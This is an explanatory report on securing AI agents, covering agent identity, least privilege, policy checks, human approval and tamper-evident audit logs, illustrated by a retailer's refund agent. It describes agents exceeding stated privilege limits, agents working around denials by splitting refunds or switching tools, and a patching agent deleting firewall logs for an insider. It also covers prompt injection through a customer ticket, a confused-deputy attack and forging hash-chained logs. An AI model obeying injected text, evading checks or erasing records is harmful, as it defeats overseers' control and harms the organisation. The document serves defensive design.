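Hallam's registry entry lists the model's release and version 9 of the standing instructions. Suppose an engineer installs version 10, which tells the agent to be more generous with refunds for late deliveries. The program still runs under the same operating-system user and from the same location, so SPIRE would issue the same identity. The payments service would not detect the change, although the agent might now pay refunds that it would have refused under version 9.

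A workable compromise is to keep the same identity when the agent changes, record the model and instruction versions with each task, and rely on the review that Hallam's entry already requires after any change. Giving the agent a new identity with every change would make changes visible, but each service would have to update its permissions every time. Engineers would soon be tempted to write a rule that accepts any version, which would remove the benefit of issuing new identities.

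SPIRE accepts custom plug-ins, so the retailer could also write one that checks a fingerprint of the instructions before SPIRE issues an identity. The model is harder to check when it runs on a vendor's computers. A plug-in on the retailer's machine can confirm which model the orchestrator is set to request but not which one the vendor runs, so the retailer has to rely on the contract and the version the vendor reports.

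### Permission and cause

SpruceID argues that credential chains make non-repudiation possible because they connect every action to a responsible person or organisation. This claim is too strong for agents. If Dana asks an agent to make a payment and her login was secure, the chain can prevent her from denying that she started the task, but it cannot show that she chose the amount or the card.

If the refund agent followed a hidden instruction in the ticket and paid a different card, the token would still be valid because Dana had permission to issue refunds, the refund agent had permission to act for her, and the payments sub-agent had permission to call the payments service. The customer, who caused the wrong payment, would not appear in the chain because he had no authority to delegate. An accidental second payment can be just as hard to spot, since both refunds could carry the same valid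 chain.

One way to reduce the harm is to separate the part of the system that plans from the part that holds credentials. Bu (2026) suggested this on the WIMSE mailing list during discussion of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. If prompt injection misleads the planner, the component that uses the credentials still has a narrower job and its own policy to enforce. At the retailer, that component could block refunds to any card except the one used for the order, but it would not stop the agent from refunding the wrong amount to that card.

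The retailer's investigator can see from the chain that Dana's session started the task and that the request passed through the refund agent and then the payments sub-agent. She knows whose records to read and which owner to call, but she cannot tell from the chain alone why £180 went to that card.

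## Limiting what an agent may do and deciding who approves

Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, works when somebody knows what that access is. Nobody can know this in advance for the refund agent, because its model chooses its steps while it runs. Most tickets need one order and one refund, but a few need the courier's tracking page or an older order that the customer has confused with the new one. If Ruth Hallam, the agent's owner, grants only what the usual ticket needs, the agent fails on the unusual ones, but if she grants everything that any ticket might need, it has far more access than it uses on each ticket.

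Narrower tools avoid part of the problem. If the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and always refunds the card used for the order, a hidden instruction in a ticket can't redirect the money to another card. According to SC Media, Ben Hanson of the vendor Zenity told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that practitioners now talk about "least agency" instead of least privilege. The phrase fits this tool because it leaves the agent less to decide. But the agent still chooses the order and the amount, so the retailer needs rules for those.

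### From a role to a single call

The oldest rules attach permissions to a role. An agent with the role "refunds" may read orders and create refunds. Hallam can review such a rule in a minute, but it applies to every customer's orders at all times. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest dividing the work into roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator, so that the agent that reads untrusted text is not the one that acts. The retailer has done roughly this by giving the refund tool to a payments sub-agent, although the sub-agent takes instructions from an agent that has read the ticket.

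Attribute rules also use facts about the request. One such rule might let the agent read an order only if it belongs to the customer on the open ticket. The agent can then read only a handful of orders instead of all of them, and nobody has to predict its steps. The facts must come from the retailer's own systems, because a model that has read a malicious ticket may supply false ones.

Permissions can also depend on the task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a check that makes one plan per task, using only the trusted objective and the catalogue of tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. For Dana's request, the plan might be to fetch the ticket and its order, refund that order and close the ticket. The code would flag an attempt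 to export the customer list. It would also flag a legitimate request to view the tracking page, because the need for it appears only in the ticket, which the planner deliberately does not read.

Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials just in time for high-impact actions and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. The retailer's payments token already expires after a minute, but an agent making ten calls a second could request 600 refunds in that time.

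The agencies therefore also want a central service to check identity and permission at every request. A fresh check can account for changes since the server issued the token, such as Dana moving to another team or another clerk refunding the order by hand. It also lets the organisation give an agent fairly broad potential access while deciding each use separately, which is probably the best available way to handle needs that nobody can list in advance.

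### The confused deputy

The agencies' procurement scenario shows what can happen without such checks. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to speed up approvals, and evaluates the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests through it. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes.

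Security engineers call this agent a confused deputy, a program that has been tricked into using its high privileges for someone who lacks them. Stronger authentication would not help, because the agent's credentials are genuine.

One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person making the request have permission for it. A trainee clerk who may not issue refunds then cannot issue one through the refund agent. This works when the service knows who made the request. It fails against a hidden instruction in a customer's ticket, because Dana and the agent both have permission to issue refunds. The retailer then has to limit refunds by order, card and amount.

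### Why the model can't enforce the limits

Those limits are easiest to write in the agent's standing instructions, but only the model enforces them there, so an attacker who steers the model through prompt injection can get it to ignore them. The instructions that Nguyen and colleagues planted succeeded in about a fifth of attempts.

Models also exceed written limits when no attacker is involved. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on email, online shopping and file tasks. In the first test, each model received 600 requests and chose among "skills", written guides to a kind of task and its scope. The skills had five levels of privilege, which the models could not see. Depending on the model, 35.5% to 52.7% of choices failed, mostly because the model picked a skill with more privilege than the request needed.

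The second test gave the models a skill's full document, including its limits, and asked which tools they would use. Failure rates over 1,543 requests ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%. They rose to between 75.0% and 97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat stated limits as advice, and that something outside the model has to enforce them.

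The percentages probably overstate the danger. The scoring counted empty answers as failures and treated any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, so an unnecessary lookup could count the same as a bulk deletion. Li and colleagues designed the requests to make broader options tempting, and the models only named tools without running them. Newer models may do better. But even a far lower rate would be a problem for an agent that makes thousands of calls a day, and the conclusion about enforcement does not depend on the exact figure.

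### One refund, from proposal to decision

The usual design has two parts. A policy decision point evaluates each tool call against the organisation's written rules and, in the version that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes, answers "allow", "deny" or "require approval". A policy enforcement point stands between the agent and the tool and carries out the answer. Dana's refund would pass through them like this:

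1. The payments sub-agent's model outputs a call to refund £180 on order 58213 to the card ending 4417. At this stage the call is only text.
2. The orchestrator passes the call to the enforcement point, which holds it there and gives it a unique number.
3. The enforcement point checks the access token and collects the facts that the rule needs. It gets Dana's and the sub-agent's permissions from the directory, the price and the original card from the order system, and any earlier refunds from the payments service. It takes none of these facts from the model.
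4. The decision point applies the rule and returns an answer.
5. If the answer is "allow", the enforcement point sends that exact call to the payments service. If it is "block", the model receives a refusal. If it is "hold", the call joins a queue for a person and the agent waits.
6. The decision point records the call's input, the result of every rule, the version of the policy and the call's unique number.

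The refund rule itself can be short enough for Hallam to read and approve:

```text
Refund rule, version 4. The first line that applies decides.

HOLD   if any fact needed below is missing
BLOCK  if the agent, or the person it acts for, may not issue refunds
BLOCK  if the card is not the one that paid for the order
BLOCK  if refunds on this order would come to more than its price
ALLOW  if refunds on this order would come to £200 or less
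       and the agent's refunds today would come to £5,000 or less
HOLD   everything else
```

After the opening line, the order follows a pattern in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which puts prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and leaves the rest to a person. Without the opening line, the others could fail unsafely. If the order system were down, the decision point could not detect that the card was wrong, and the "allow" line might let a £180 refund through.

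Counting the total refunded on the order also deals with the retry that could pay the customer £360. If the order cost less than £360, the decision point would block the second £180 refund because the total would exceed the price. Otherwise, it would hold the second refund because the total would exceed £200. This works only if the decision point has a record of the first payment, which a slow payments service may not have reported yet. The decision point should therefore set aside £180 against the order when it allows the first call, and release that amount only if the payments service confirms that the payment failed.

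*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. An agent that cannot refund £300 in one payment might try two payments of £150, which the total would catch. It might also issue a £300 voucher through a different tool, which this rule does not cover. Hallam needs a matching rule for vouchers, and the enforcement point should block any tool that has no rule.

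The enforcement point also has to be unavoidable. *No Decision Without a Record* implements it as a software library that wraps each tool. A library is easy to install, but a program that calls the payments service directly would bypass it. The retailer can prevent this by having the payments service reject refunds that don't come through the enforcement point.

### How well the checks work

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built and tested an open-source tool of this kind. Aegis suspends each call and extracts all its text, including deeply nested text. It checks the text against 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as a destructive command inside a database query, and then applies the organisation's own policies. It allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks those that violate a policy and holds high-risk ones for a person to review. It also keeps signed records.

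Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test. It raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries containing the word "OR", which can also signal an attack. The check added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Yuan and colleagues ran the checking service on a local machine, and the delay could be longer with a distant one.

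Aegis's blocking of all 48 attacks is weaker evidence than it may seem. Yuan and colleagues both built the tool and chose the attacks. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, a tool that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48 (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the true miss rate could be about 6%. Real attackers can also adapt to the patterns, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss unfamiliar variants. Aegis also cannot stop calls that bypass its library. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Aegis paper, reasonably cite the results as evidence that such checks are practical, without claiming that they make agents safe.

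False alarms would matter more in daily use than in the test. At 4,000 calls a day, a rate of 1.2% would mean 48 false alarms. Stricter settings can cause many more. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test of another system, in which the default settings blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls. The strictest settings blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate calls. Few organisations would accept that for an agent that handles refunds, though some might for one that can change the payroll.

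Checks on tool calls also miss harm that happens inside a permitted call. For example, a coding agent may ask to run a script that looks like a routine check but overwrites the passwords for a cloud account. *AgentBouncer* (2026) inspects the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. In its example, a language model reviewed these requests and stopped the script from touching the passwords, because a routine check didn't need them. The system wrongly denied at least one request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result. A team whose agents run arbitrary code probably needs this second layer, but the retailer can manage without it because each of the refund agent's tools does one fixed thing.

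Neither Aegis's patterns nor operating-system monitoring could distinguish a deserved £180 refund from an undeserved one. The retailer's own rule can check the card and the total, but a person should decide whether the customer has a good case for £450.

### Which actions to hold

The three most useful properties for deciding which actions need a person's approval are whether the organisation can undo the action, how much money is at stake, and what data the action exposes. According to IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026), security leaders at the conference made a similar distinction for defensive security work. They would automate reversible, high-volume tasks and keep human approval for high-risk ones.

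| Proposed action | Can the retailer undo it? | What is at stake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order on the open ticket | Nothing to undo | One customer's details | Allow |
| Issue a £20 voucher | Yes, until the customer spends it | £20 | Allow |
| Refund £180 to the original card | Only if the customer returns the money | £180 | Allow, within the daily total |
| Refund £450 to the original card | Only if the customer returns the money | £450 | Hold |
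| Delete an order record | Only from a backup | Evidence for a later dispute | Hold |
| Refund any amount to a different card | Hardly ever | The full refund, and a common route for fraud | Block |
| Send 5,000 customers' orders to an outside address | No | Personal data on 5,000 people | Block |

Blocking an action is better than holding it for approval when no approver should allow it. If a customer's old card has expired, a clerk can arrange the refund by hand, so the agent never needs the ability to pay a new card.

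The approver should be someone who is allowed to make the same refund themselves and who did not start the task. For the £450 refund, that could be Dana's team leader. Someone in the security team could confirm that the agent had permission but would not know whether the customer's complaint was reasonable. Hallam sets the rule and checks a sample of the results, so if she also approved every refund, nobody would be checking her approvals.

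### What the approver needs to see

Approval achieves little if the prompt doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

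An approval prompt may describe an action clearly and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse unless the prompt also shows where the file's contents came from.

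They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per prompt and 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, with its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
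| Exact action, the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People at work may well do worse than the volunteers, who knew that their job was to judge requests and saw far more unsafe ones than a clerk would in a normal week.

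With the best prompt, reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, that prompt was no better than the log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either one. The consequences shown on the screen also have to be correct. In a separate test, the software that works them out detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have had no warning of the rest.

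For the £450 refund, the team leader's screen should show Dana's original request, the exact amount, order and card, earlier refunds on the order, and what the agent read before it proposed the payment. These facts should come from the retailer's systems, because agents' accounts of their work are often incomplete. The agent's explanation can go underneath, labelled as the agent's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds an indication of how reversible the action is, a button to modify it, and a clear notice that the agent will pause if nobody answers. A modified refund is a new call, so it has to go through the rule again. An approved refund that has waited for an hour should also go through the rule again, because another clerk may have paid the customer in the meantime.

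The approval record should include the approver's name, the exact call, the facts shown on the screen, the version of the rule, the decision, and when the prompt appeared and the approver answered. A reviewer who approves a £450 refund after two seconds has probably not read it. Nian and colleagues explain why earlier attempts also belong in the record. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. Without the first attempt, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had corrected the email or worked around the check.

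### The reviewer's workload

Suppose the retailer's agents make 4,000 calls a day and the rules hold 5% of them, or 200 requests, for review. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 6.7 hours, which is most of one person's working day. If the requests arrive evenly over eight hours, a new one comes in every 2.4 minutes. The reviewer could finish in under two hours by working at the 33 seconds per request that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt, but their volunteers approved many unsafe requests at that speed.

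People who face a stream of such prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe.

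Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, which summarised the results, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default for most of its customers in August 2026. Coding commands are also harder to read than refunds. Still, the decline within a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

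The testers' early performance may be more worrying than their later decline. Even when fresh, they let through about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main cause. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests another cause, finding that most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line.

People may also approve overreach because it looks helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group first wrote standing rules and blocked only about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when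 asked, they approved 133 of 199 actions that exceeded the task. Some of these actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and participants might reasonably have welcomed them, but an "ask" rule gives little protection if users approve nearly every request.

### Whether approval is worth having

ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues against relying on approval at all. It warns that people trust automated suggestions too much, and that a strategy that depends on someone spotting a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log has already failed. It recommends that people audit the rules and guardrails instead of individual transactions. Anthropic's results support this argument as it applies to frequent, technical prompts. At 4,000 calls a day, Hallam would learn more from an hour spent auditing the refund rule than from an hour spent clicking through approvals.

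Automated review also has weaknesses. The classifier in Anthropic's test missed 11% of the dangerous commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often to have a language model review actions, and that users may have little or no control over that model. A classifier also can't be held responsible for a £450 refund, and it has no information about the retailer's promise to give this customer special treatment.

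The better response is to ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but developers may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the figure is evidence of attention but not much evidence of how many unsafe plans people catch.

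Organisations can reduce the number of approval prompts without giving agents more permissions by using a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's mistakes can do little damage. Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that sandboxes take effort to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox suits code and files, but it can't contain a refund, because the money leaves the retailer's account as soon as the payment goes through.

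For refunds, Hallam can review the held calls each month. If team leaders approve every refund between £200 and £250, she can raise the limit. If they always refuse a certain kind of request, the rule should block it. If this cut the share of held calls from 5% to 1%, the team leaders would have 40 requests a day, or about 80 minutes of work, and enough time to read each one.

She also needs to know whether the team leaders catch bad requests. A high approval rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is reading the requests. The security team can find out by occasionally adding a fake request that breaks the policy, such as a £450 refund on an order that the customer signed for, and counting how many the team leaders refuse. The enforcement point must recognise these fakes and never pay them, even if someone approves them. If the team leaders miss most of them, the retailer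 should assume that its approval step adds delay but little protection, and build the protection into the rule instead.

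## Recording what an agent did and protecting the record

Nobody can check a payment decision later without a record of it, whether the refund rule allows the payment or a team leader approves it. The record must contain the right facts, and the retailer must be able to show that nobody has altered or removed them. Nian and colleagues divide these needs into their five dimensions of auditability and define measurements for each.

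### What an auditor has to establish

They start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach, written V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the protection on the evidence. Each dimension supplies one part of the verdict.

Action recoverability means the record includes every action that matters to a policy, in enough detail to reconstruct it. The line "service-account-7 called refund" records the refund but omits the amount, the order and the card.

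Lifecycle coverage means recording the phases of a run, such as a retry, a wait for approval or a handover to a sub-agent. Without it, a refund issued after a blocked attempt would look like one that succeeded on the first attempt.

Policy checkability means that someone can tell from the record alone whether an action complied with policy. Nian and colleagues limit this to structural policies, which a program can check, such as a rule that refunds above £200 need approval. The term doesn't cover a policy of treating customers fairly.

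Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain, from the program that carried out the action back to the person who started the task. Evidence integrity means protecting the record from undetected changes. The other four dimensions depend on it, because without it a forger could insert a plausible amount, approval and chain.

Nian and colleagues argue that any sixth dimension would either fall under one of these five or, like privacy, limit how an organisation collects evidence. They don't prove this formally, but the list works well as a specification for a log.

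### The record for one refund

With the identities, permissions and checks that the retailer is introducing, the record of Dana's refund could look like this:

| Field | Value | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task 20931, which Dana started at 09:59:52 on 9 November 2026 with "Settle this ticket" | Context |
| Agents and versions | Refund agent, instructions version 9; payments sub-agent, instructions version 3; model release of 14 July 2026, as the vendor reported it | Context |
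| Inputs | Ticket 7714, from the customer, fetched at 09:59:54; order 58213, from the order system, fetched at 09:59:57; a fingerprint of each text | Context |
| Action | Refund £180.00 on order 58213 to the card ending 4417 | Action |
| Earlier attempts | None | Context |
| Authority | On behalf of Dana, through the refund agent and the payments sub-agent; scope refund:create; token valid from 10:00:00 to 10:01:00 | Responsibility |
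| Decision | ALLOW at 10:00:01 under refund rule version 4; order price £180, earlier refunds on the order £0, agent's earlier refunds that day £640 | Policy |
| Approval | Not required | Policy |
| Outcome | Payments service confirmed £180.00 at 10:00:04, with its own reference number | Action |
| Owner | Ruth Hallam | Responsibility |
| Protection | Entry number, fingerprint of the previous entry, fingerprint of this entry, signature | Integrity |

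Entering "None" or "Not required" in a record is better than leaving a field blank. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase.

These facts come from several programs. If developers write the logging code separately for each tool, they will eventually forget one. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) finds that current agent frameworks apply logging inconsistently and proposes a single component that wraps every tool function. The component writes one entry before the action, one after it, and one if it fails, and links them to the request that triggered the action. If the orchestrator crashes during a payment, the log contains a start entry but no end entry, so the investigator knows where to look.

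Yu's code example stores the time, the session, the function's name and the phase, but not its arguments, so a retailer that copied it unchanged would log every refund without the amount.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log for facts that change less often than refunds do, such as which instructions were live in November and who approved them. Small programs called emitters capture events from the tools that train, deploy and monitor a model. A store keeps these events in order, and auditors search and verify them through a separate layer. People also record approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements of compliance in the same log, with the name of whoever decided, their reasons and any conditions.

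Every event has the same core fields, including the actor, the time and identifiers for the model and the deployment. As Nian and colleagues point out, the design follows a model's lifecycle and has no events for tool calls, retries or sub-agents. The retailer therefore needs both kinds of log. If each refund's record includes the deployment identifier, an investigator can trace the £180 to the person who approved version 9 of the instructions.

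### Scoring a log

Nian and colleagues define two metrics for each dimension. In an invented example, agents settle several tickets in one long run. The run has eight phases and 20 actions that matter to a policy, and each action has a responsibility chain of three links. The log lacks one phase, a retry with two actions.

| Metric | How to calculate it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Recorded actions ÷ all relevant actions | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 |
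| Record fidelity | Average share of required fields, across recorded actions only | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Observed phases ÷ all phases | 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 |
| Gap burden | Steps, or time, in the unobserved phases | 2 steps |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Policies that the record can decide ÷ all structural policies | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
| Audit detection latency | Time from a violation until the record allows someone to detect it | Undefined, as no violation has come to light |
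| Attribution completeness | Actions with a complete chain ÷ all relevant actions | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 |
| Attribution chain depth | Average number of links recovered, across all relevant actions | (12 × 3 + 6 × 1) ÷ 20 = 2.1 |
| Integrity strength | 0 for none, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed | 2 |
| Verification cost | Time needed to verify the whole record | 4 seconds |

The chain depth assumes that six of the recorded actions identify only the program that carried them out.

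These figures have different denominators, which matters when a supplier quotes them. Record fidelity excludes the two missing actions. If every action has eight required fields, the log contains 108 of the 160 fields it should have, or 67.5%, although its fidelity is 75%. A supplier could raise the log's fidelity by deleting the worst entries, but this would lower its coverage. Attribution completeness counts the missing actions as failures. Among only the recorded actions, it would be 12 out of 18, or 67%.

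The attribution formula counts links backwards from the program that acted and stops at the first gap. If the payments log identifies the payments sub-agent and Dana but omits the refund agent between them, it gets credit for only one link, even though it names the right person. This strictness makes sense because an investigator with that log would not know which agent's records to read next.

Under the formal definition, a run is auditable only if seven of the ten metrics each meet a threshold set by the organisation, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on another. The other three metrics, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe how good or how laborious an audit would be. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. If the retailer required, for example, 0.9 on each of the five rates, this log would pass on coverage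 and fail on the rest.

An average can also hide gaps in the actions that matter most. If four of the 20 actions were refunds and both missing actions were among them, coverage would be 90% overall but only 50% for refunds. The retailer should measure coverage of payments separately and accept nothing below 100%. It also needs to get the total of 20 from a source independent of the log, such as the payments service's own ledger.

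### How one missing field can defeat a policy check

The fifth policy in the invented log is undecidable, meaning that the auditor can't establish either compliance or a violation. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if any field it needs is missing from every step that could have supplied that field, however many events the log contains.

The retailer requires approval for refunds of more than £200 on any one order. A log might record the amount, card, time, agent and clerk for every refund, but not the order number. If it showed two £180 refunds to the same card within a minute, an investigator could not tell whether a faulty retry had refunded one order twice, breaking the rule, or two orders had each been properly refunded. More entries in the same format would not help, because they would also lack the order number.

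Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful for planning what to log. Hallam should first list the policies she may have to prove compliance with, then write down the fields each one needs, and only then decide what to log.

The proposition covers only fields that are missing from every record, but a real log may include the approver's name for 39 large refunds and lack it for the fortieth. The policy then passes the proposition's test, even though an auditor can't tell whether the fortieth refund complied. An auditor also doesn't always need every field. For example, a missing approver doesn't matter for a £180 refund that needed no approval.

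### Linking the records

Tracing supplies the common reference number that the retailer's original logs lacked. It gives each task a trace identifier, and each step, or span, an identifier of its own. Every span also includes the identifier of the step that started it, so software can arrange the steps as a tree:

```text
Trace 4f9a: Dana's ticket
  a1  refund agent settles the ticket
    b1  fetch ticket
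    b2  fetch order
    b3  payments sub-agent runs
      c1  refund £180
        d1  rule check: ALLOW
        d2  payments service: paid
    b4  close ticket
```

The programs pass the identifiers along with each request. If the payments service drops them, the branch stops at c1, and the investigator has to match times again. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends putting a gateway between agents and their tools that logs every call with its decision and trace identifier, so that the link does not depend on each tool's developer.

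OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, has conventions for AI agents. They define spans for running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool, and common field names for details such as the agent, model and tool. A team can then read traces from different suppliers with the same software. OpenTelemetry published these conventions as work in progress and has renamed fields between versions, so each record should include the version it follows.

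The conventions' defaults leave out much of what an auditor needs. Prompts, tool arguments and results are optional because they can be large and sensitive, so a default trace may show a refund call without the £180 amount. The retailer also has to add its own fields for the policy version, the approver and the delegation chain. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save money, and drop data when a queue fills up. Both practices are acceptable for measuring speed, but either could remove the record of a refund that a customer disputes.

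A trace also shows which step started another, but not which information a step relied on, so an investigator has to infer those dependencies, as Nian and colleagues point out. Provenance graphs record them directly. PROV, a web standard from 2013, describes data, activities and the people or programs responsible, and connects them with relations such as "used", "was generated by" and "acted on behalf of". PROV-AGENT, a research model from 2025, extends PROV to agents' prompts, model calls and tools. For Dana's refund, a provenance graph would connect the £180 figure to the model call that produced it, and that call to the ticket, the order and the standing instructions.

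If the security team later found a malicious ticket, they could use such a graph to list every action that followed from a model call that included the ticket. But the graph would not show whether the ticket caused the refund. The model receives all its inputs together, so the graph draws the same "used" link to each of them, including any that made no difference. PROV also does not determine whether an action complied with policy or prevent anyone from editing the graph. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) addresses part of this with a graph of agents' actions that includes each human decision to approve, modify or deny, and by keeping every version of the policies.

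The record can also include the model's written reasoning, as incomplete evidence of why the agent acted. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testable explanations from narratives that rationalise an outcome afterwards.

### Protecting the record, step by step

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example in which a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to delete firewall logs. The agent complies because it can write to almost any file on the company's devices. This destroys the evidence of what the insider did on the network, without anyone having to break encryption.

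The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs, so programs that the agent cannot control, such as the enforcement point, have to write the entries. The storage should also be append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones cannot be changed or deleted until a set date. The agent's attempt to tidy up would then fail. But a system administrator may be able to turn this setting off, and someone who steals the administrator's login could then edit an entry without leaving a trace.

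A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. Each entry's fingerprint covers its own text and the fingerprint before it. *No Decision Without a Record* gives the formula as hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the entry in a fixed format, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two. Here are three entries with invented fingerprints, cut to four characters from the usual 64:

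| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule allowed £180 on order 58213 | start | a31f |
| 2 | Payments service paid £180 | a31f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Refund agent closed the ticket | 7c09 | e5b2 |

Suppose someone changes £180 to £80 in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 19d4, which doesn't match the 7c09 in the log. If the forger replaces 7c09 with 19d4, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose fingerprint depended on 7c09. But anybody can calculate a fingerprint, so the forger can recalculate entry 3's as well and make the whole chain consistent again.

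Digital signatures make a log harder to forge. The program that writes the log signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key can recalculate the fingerprints but cannot sign the new entries. The Aegis tool from Yuan and colleagues uses both fingerprints and signatures. Each agent has its own signing key, and the chain of fingerprints covers the agent's decisions and the details of human reviews. This gives Aegis the top score for integrity strength.

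A signature proves only that whoever signed the entry had the key. If the payments sub-agent's key is in a file that the sub-agent can read, an attacker who controls the sub-agent can sign anything. The retailer should keep signing keys with the enforcement point, preferably in hardware that signs entries without releasing the key. An entry with a valid signature can still be false, for example if the payments service reports the wrong amount.

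None of these measures can bring back a deleted entry, so the last step is to keep a copy that the agent can't reach. The company in the agencies' scenario could send each firewall log line to a separate system as it is written, using an account that neither the patching agent nor its administrators control. Deleting the file on the device would then leave the copy intact. For a very large log, the retailer could send only the latest fingerprint to an outside party every few minutes. If the outside party has the fingerprint e5b2, the forger's rewritten chain no longer matches, although the original text would still be lost. Ojewale and colleagues suggest public timestamping services for this purpose.

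The longer the delay between copies, the more an attacker can erase. *No Decision Without a Record* tested a system that protected its chain with signed checkpoints at intervals. At any time, up to several hundred of the newest entries were not yet covered by a checkpoint, and a dishonest administrator could have deleted them without detection. For refunds, the retailer should copy every entry immediately.

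Under the agencies' rule, a person must review any request to delete logs. That review would have exposed the insider even if every technical protection had failed, as long as the reviewer was someone else.

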